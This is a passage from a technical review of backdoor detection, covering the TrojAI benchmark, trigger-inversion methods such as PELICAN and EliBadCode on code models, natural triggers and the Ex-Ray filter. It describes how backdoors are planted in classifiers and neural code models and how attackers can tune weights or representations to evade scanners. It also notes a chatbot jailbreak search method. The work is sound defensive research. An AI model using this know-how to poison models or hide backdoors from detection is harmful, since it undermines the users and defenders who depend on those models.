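Two other groups, at Purdue University and Indiana University, have many entries in the same table for images and text. Purdue's methods included K-Arm and FeatureRE, which reconstruct triggers. Neither group has an entry for any security round. The table therefore contains no clear case of trigger inversion succeeding on PDFs, Android apps, traffic or Windows programs.

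### Why traffic was harder

ICSI and SRI did almost equally badly on traffic. ICSI's researchers argue that a backdoor is harder to find in a large model because many small changes to the weights can have the same effect as a few big ones. The model sizes in the table of rounds fit this explanation, since a traffic model takes up about seven times as much space as an Android model and over 300 times as much as a PDF model.

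The first traffic round also had only 48 training models, compared with 120 in the PDF and Android rounds. Larger models produce more statistics, so a detector needs more examples to learn which ones matter. The networks and data differed too.

A score from the second traffic round would have helped separate these explanations, but the final report's results tables for weight analysis and trigger inversion have none labelled as coming from that round. The round used the same types of network but had 384 training models, so a much higher score would have suggested that the shortage of examples was the cause, although the randomized addresses would have complicated the comparison slightly. The tables also have no score labelled as coming from the packer round, which had the most test models of the five.

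The traffic scores are also imprecise. With 48 test models, half of them backdoored, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.72 is roughly 0.57 to 0.87 by a standard approximation, so the detectors could be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to quite useful. By the same approximation, an AUC of 0.99 on 120 models has a margin of about 0.02, so the difference between traffic and the other two rounds is unlikely to be due to chance.

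### From a benchmark to one suspicious model

TrojAI's main strength is that the teams didn't choose the test models and couldn't inspect them. NIST checked one image round for signs that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Detectors didn't score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions don't seem to have given teams a large unfair advantage in that round.

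A bigger concern is that teams in the Android round were given 120 examples of the same kind of classifier, trained on the same data by the same people, and knew which ones were backdoored. Someone who buys a malware classifier usually has only that one model. The buyer could train example models, as Yang's team did for MNTD, but would have to guess the seller's data, network design and type of trigger.

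When NIST ran image detectors on rounds they weren't built for, some lost most of their accuracy. One team did well on the third image round but poorly on the second and fourth. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset in question and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

The Android triggers also came from Severi's explanation-guided approach, which other detectors can recognize. MNTD detected it far better than it detected Jigsaw Puzzle. The descriptions of the five rounds mention no selective backdoor like Jigsaw Puzzle, so an AUC of 0.99 may be weak evidence of how well a detector would handle one.

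About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, which is probably a far higher share than a buyer would encounter. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 might catch 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If 100 models out of 10,000 had backdoors, it would flag 95 of those and 495 clean ones. Only about one in six flagged models would have a backdoor, so the buyer would need another way to check them.

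Weight statistics provide little help in finding the trigger, which would be the obvious check. In the four-weight example, the minimum of −2.4 shows that the layer contains an extreme weight but not which feature it belongs to. An analyst could look for that feature in the first layer, and this might work in a small PDF model. TrojAI's AUCs don't measure how well a detector finds the trigger, because TrojAI only scored whether the detector could tell clean models from backdoored ones.

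Reese and colleagues recognize this weakness. They write that weight analysis gives a probability without explicit evidence of a backdoor, and that an attacker could adjust the weights to avoid detection. They suggest screening models quickly with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. The plan is sensible, but trigger inversion still lacks evidence for security classifiers.

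The reported limits of trigger inversion also apply to these rounds. Inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, but a 30-feature PDF trigger takes up 22% of the available features. Inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data, which the combined greedy strategy is designed to achieve. It also often needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

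False alarms from natural triggers were a major problem throughout the programme, and Purdue built a filter called Ex-Ray to reduce them in image models. The organizers also tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool an unpoisoned model. If a commercial malware classifier has not had the same treatment, a trigger search would probably find more natural triggers in it than in TrojAI's models.

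The missing experiment should now be fairly easy to run. NIST lists the 120 previously hidden Android holdout models as available and says the backdoored ones have a known trigger. Researchers could run a trigger search on every model, limited to hardware and permission features, and count how many of the planted features it recovers, then do the same count for the features an attribution method ranks highest. The results on the clean models would show how often each method finds a convincing trigger that nobody planted.

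## Trigger searches in models of program code

Trigger inversion has worked on models that take program code as input, even though code is discrete, like an app's permissions, and must obey strict rules to be valid. *PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) searched 15 neural networks that nobody had poisoned and found working triggers in all of them, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it.

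### Searching a dictionary of instructions

The 15 models analyse binary code, the machine instructions of a compiled program. They perform five tasks: finding where functions or certain instructions begin, identifying a function's arguments, predicting its name, identifying the compiler settings used to build it, and matching similar functions. None of them detects malware, but malware analysts rely on tools like these, and a misleading function name could cause an analyst to overlook what the malware does.

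The team first tried a method borrowed from work on language models, which builds a trigger out of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. For a model that infers function arguments, the method returned three copies of "MOV", three opening brackets and four copies of "RDX". Adding these tokens changed the model's output for more than 90% of functions. In the team's two examples, the model predicted a third argument that didn't exist. This mistake makes some sense, because MOV with a bracket accesses memory, and compiled programs often use the register RDX to pass a third argument. But no processor instruction has the trigger's form, so it can't be put into a program.

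PELICAN instead chooses from a dictionary of 119,640 instructions, which the team collected from benchmark programs compiled with many different settings. Anything it picks is therefore a valid instruction. Trying every combination of three would take 119,640³, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>, attempts, so the search needs guidance from the model's gradients. It represents each instruction in the trigger as a blend of the whole dictionary,

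t = Σ<sub>i</sub> γ<sub>i</sub>d(i), with γ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i</sub> γ<sub>i</sub> = 1

where d(i) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent instruction *i*, and γ<sub>i</sub> is that instruction's weight. Gradient descent shifts weight towards the instructions that cause the most errors. Ideally one instruction ends up with all the weight. That doesn't always happen, so PELICAN keeps the five with the largest weights as candidates, which gives it some protection against the rounding problem that fractional masks have. A search took about 30 minutes per model.

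The average attack success rate (ASR) was 64% with one trigger instruction, 86% with three and 95% with seven. Zhang and colleagues give 86.09% for three instructions in their introduction, but the results for the individual models average 86.49%. Three of the models read raw bytes, so the team searched for byte triggers in them instead of using the dictionary. Without those models, the average for three instructions is 84%.

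ASR is looser here than in most backdoor research because it counts any function that the model got right before the change and wrong afterwards, whatever the wrong answer was. The team also ran a stricter test on five models, in which seven instructions had to force one chosen answer. PELICAN succeeded 86–94% of the time, compared with 0–46% for randomly chosen instructions, so disturbing the code does not fully explain its success.

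For comparison, the team adapted the language-model method to produce valid instructions by gradually removing operations that need more operands until what remained was legal. Across seven models, this version averaged 43% with three instructions, against 84% for PELICAN, which applies the validity rules during the search.

An added instruction could easily break a program, so PELICAN rewrites some of the surrounding code to make the trigger perform part of the program's original computation, then checks that the new code is equivalent to the old. When the team had the source code, every altered test program still produced the expected output. When they had only the compiled program, 93.3% did. Because of the rewriting, a three-instruction trigger changes more than three instructions, and the edits averaged 11% of the function's original length.

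The triggers also worked on two commercial tools whose models the team couldn't inspect. DeepDi is a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, and BinaryAI finds similar code. A byte trigger found on a different model cut DeepDi's average score for locating functions from 92% to 17%. Because this was a byte trigger, the result is weak evidence about the dictionary search. Zhang and colleagues reported both problems to the developers. DeepDi's developers acknowledged theirs and began working on it, and BinaryAI's said that a new design had already removed the problem.

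### Recovering a planted trigger from source code

In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a search would recover a planted trigger, which PELICAN's experiments can't show. They poisoned 27 source-code models for three tasks: spotting defective code, recognizing two pieces of code that do the same thing, and finding code that matches a description. The triggers were names of functions or variables. In the first task, for example, a backdoored model would classify defective code as sound if it contained a function named "testo_init".

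Their method, EliBadCode, starts with a small set of clean samples and has five steps:

1. Remove every token that can't legally appear in a name. For one model and the Java language, this cuts the vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838.
2. Hide each name in a sample in turn and measure how much the model's loss changes. Put the candidate trigger where the change is smallest.
3. Start with five random tokens. Use gradients to list promising replacements for each, try 64 random single-token replacements from those lists, and keep the best. Repeat this 100 times.
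4. Remove the tokens of the resulting trigger one at a time, and keep only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. Sun and colleagues call this trigger anchoring.
5. Add the remaining tokens to some clean samples, keep the correct labels, and continue training the model's last layer.

The third step is a form of greedy coordinate gradient, a search that other researchers developed to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. It uses gradients only to suggest replacement tokens and then tests real tokens, so it never has to round a blend of tokens to a single real one.

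The second step is meant to avoid natural triggers. In one example, an unplanted string fooled the model only in certain positions, while the planted trigger worked in every position. Searching in a position where the model is hard to fool should therefore favour the planted trigger. Leaving out this step roughly doubled the number of search rounds needed, but the repaired model was just as good.

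Leaving out the vocabulary filter was much worse. In the one setting where the team tried this, the search failed and ASR was still 100% after retraining, compared with 0.24% with the filter. This is direct evidence that limiting a search to valid edits can help it find a planted trigger. Five tokens can form about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations from the full vocabulary, and the filter makes that number about 320 times smaller. But the filter allows only names, so EliBadCode would miss a trigger made from a whole added statement.

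The table gives the range across three model designs for the two classification tasks.

| How the attacker chose the name | Defective code: ASR before | After | Matching code: ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function name | 98–100% | 0–2% | 100% | 3–6% |
| Short fixed addition to a name | about 100% | 2–3% | 100% | 5–8% |
| Name chosen by an optimizer | 95–96% | 10–11% | 93–95% | 14–16% |

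Continuing to train on clean samples without the recovered trigger left ASR above 92% in every case the team tried, so the repair depended on the trigger. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy loss of 0.01% from the repair for the short fixed addition on defective code, but the detailed results show a loss of about 1.2 percentage points. Those models were only 63–65% accurate before the repair.

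The recovered triggers only roughly matched the planted ones. Sun and colleagues measured the difference by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. For the ten-character trigger "testo_init", anchoring reduced this count from 16 to six on one task and from 14 to five on the other. Anchoring also helped the repair, because repairing the model with useless tokens impairs its handling of ordinary names. Without anchoring, accuracy on code containing those tokens fell to 55%.

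A rough copy of the trigger was enough to repair the model, as in Tian and colleagues' malware experiment. EliBadCode also worked on planted triggers longer than the five tokens it searches for, though less well the longer they were. With a ten-token trigger, ASR after repair was 5% on the defective-code task and 9% on the matching-code task.

It is less clear how well EliBadCode recognizes a clean model. Sun and colleagues report no false alarms, but they tested only six clean models, and a method with a 39% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of clearing all six. They identify the backdoored class with an outlier test on the results for each class. If this is the test from Neural Cleanse, it can't work on their two-class tasks, and they don't explain how they solved this problem.

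For the classification tasks, Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who gives the poisoned samples the target label, whatever the code does. As with the flipped labels in the traffic experiments, this probably makes the trigger stand out more, which would also make the search easier than in clean-label malware poisoning.

### Triggers that nobody planted

All 15 of PELICAN's models had triggers, although none had been poisoned. The clean Android classifiers in the *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiments had triggers of 21 features. If a search finds a working trigger in every clean model, finding one in a suspicious model is no evidence of poisoning. To be evidence, the trigger has to differ from those in clean models, for example by being much smaller.

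Natural triggers are common in other kinds of model too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a 2022 preprint by Tao, Wang and colleagues, searched 56 models downloaded from the internet for the kinds of trigger used in 20 published backdoor attacks. Of these models, 40 classified images, 14 processed text and two analysed binary code. The search found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one widely used image classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a text model misjudge 90% of film reviews.

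The two binary-code models had triggers of five instructions that worked more than 80% of the time, but the preprint gives no further details. Tao, Cheng and colleagues published a revised version in 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, which leaves out those two models and still reports 315 triggers in the other 54. This survey therefore provides little evidence about security models.

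The total also depends on what counts as a trigger. A trigger qualified if it was no larger than the one in the matching published attack. One of those attacks covers half the image with a picture from another class, so it is unsurprising that the label changes. Older scanners found far fewer, with 24 for Neural Cleanse and 53 for ABS, all patches or similar local changes.

Most natural triggers seem to come from the training data. Tao's team trained three image models, each on a different random 80% of the same dataset. A trigger made for one worked 81–96% of the time on the others. Zhang and colleagues traced one of PELICAN's triggers to an instruction that compilers often use to copy a function's third argument into a particular register when that argument is an integer. The model had learned to treat the instruction as a sign of an integer argument, even in functions where it meant something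 else.

To measure such patterns, they divided the share of functions in the target class that contain the trigger by the share in all other classes. An instruction found in 8% of one class and 1% of the rest would score 8. Classes with higher scores were generally easier to force. A malware vendor couldn't use this score to identify sabotage, because clean-label poisoning would also raise it by making the trigger more common in harmless files.

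### Comparing a trigger with the real difference between classes

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed a test for telling natural triggers from planted ones. They reasoned that a natural trigger uses features that distinguish the two classes, while a planted trigger usually depends on something else. Suppose a search finds a patch that makes an image model classify horses as deer. A patch that resembles antlers should affect the same internal features as a real deer, while a yellow square should affect different ones.

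Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of internal features that can swap the labels of horses and deer when their values are exchanged. It records the result as a mask M<sub>1</sub>, with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. It then makes a second mask, M<sub>2</sub>, by comparing ordinary horses with horses carrying the patch. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>) > β × min(Σ M<sub>1</sub>, Σ M<sub>2</sub>)

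where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In a made-up network with five internal features, M<sub>1</sub> might be (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0). An antler patch with the mask (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) overlaps it by 1.8, which is all of the smaller mask. A yellow square with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 0, 1) overlaps it by only 0.2 out of 2.2, or 9%. A second check allows for errors in the search. If each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of samples, the trigger also counts as natural.

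The exchange of features has to work in both directions, because a patch may change the label from horse to deer by hiding the horse's features without adding anything that looks like a deer. Testing only whether deer features make the model label a horse as a deer would miss this.

Liu's team tested Ex-Ray on image models from the TrojAI programme. The table covers polygon-shaped triggers in the second image round. The team used DeepLift, an attribution method, to compare only the most important internal features.

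| Method (2021) | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 92% | 39% |
| ABS, then DeepLift | 55% | 2% |
| ABS, then Ex-Ray | 72% | 3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 60% |
| Neural Cleanse, then Ex-Ray | 50% | 13% |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed about a fifth of the backdoors ABS had found and nearly a third of those Neural Cleanse had found. Attribution dismissed even more real backdoors. Liu and colleagues explain that attribution finds the features that matter for a class, which aren't always the ones that separate it from another class.

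One of the mistakes is particularly relevant to malware. Ex-Ray labeled a planted trigger, a red polygon, as natural because the target class happened to be a sign with a red border. Attackers who poison malware classifiers often choose features that already suggest harmless software. For example, Ex-Ray would probably label the explanation-guided trigger in Nguyen and colleagues' tests as natural, because it also worked on most malware in a clean model.

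An attacker who controls training can also aim for this result. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that images with the trigger produced internal values similar to those of the target class. Detecting the backdoor meant wrongly flagging up to 65% of clean models, but the extra training lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

The Ex-Ray experiments all used images. The test compares internal features and needs only two classes, so someone could try it on a neural network that reads Android or EMBER features. It wouldn't work on a tree ensemble, which has no internal layers.

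For network traffic, Spelter and colleagues' comparison with a trusted baseline is a similar test. The survey of downloaded models suggests trying the recovered trigger on a separately trained clean model, which requires no access to internal features. If the trigger also works there, poisoning can't fully explain it. The result is less conclusive if the trigger fails, because natural triggers don't always transfer between model designs. Tao's team found that triggers from one common type of image network rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer type.

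### False alarm or weakness

For a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged a model, a natural trigger is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's builders shouldn't be blamed for similarities between its classes, and that backdoor scanners need low false-alarm rates for the same reason virus scanners do. A buyer who acts on a false alarm could discard a good model and replace it with another that has the same trigger, since natural triggers often come from the data.

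For a defender who wants to stop malware, the same trigger is a weakness that an attacker can exploit without poisoning anything. DeepDi's developers treated PELICAN's finding as a flaw in their product, although nobody suggested sabotage. Treating the trigger as a flaw is more useful in security, provided that a real program can contain the trigger. A few ordinary instructions could be a threat, but a string of three MOVs and three brackets is not, because no program can contain it. Defenders should therefore check whether a trigger can go into a real file before asking who caused it.

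Whether a trigger was planted or natural still affects how a vendor should respond. If it was planted, the vendor needs to find the poisoned files and distrust the data feed that supplied them. A natural trigger calls for more varied data or a different way of training, and it may be harder to remove. Liu's team tried to repair five clean and five backdoored image models by retraining them with the triggers a search had found. In the backdoored models, the smallest working trigger grew from 19 pixels to 97, and accuracy fell by 1 point. In the clean models, it grew only from 26 pixels to 60, and accuracy fell by almost 3 points.

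Tao and colleagues found that several methods for removing planted backdoors had little effect on natural triggers. Model hardening, which searches for new triggers throughout retraining and teaches the model to ignore them, worked better. On one image model, it cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 93% to 91%. Triggers that changed the overall style of an image still worked 73% of the time. A malware vendor would probably have to harden its model against each kind of edit separately. A two-point loss of accuracy could also cause the model to block a lot of legitimate software.
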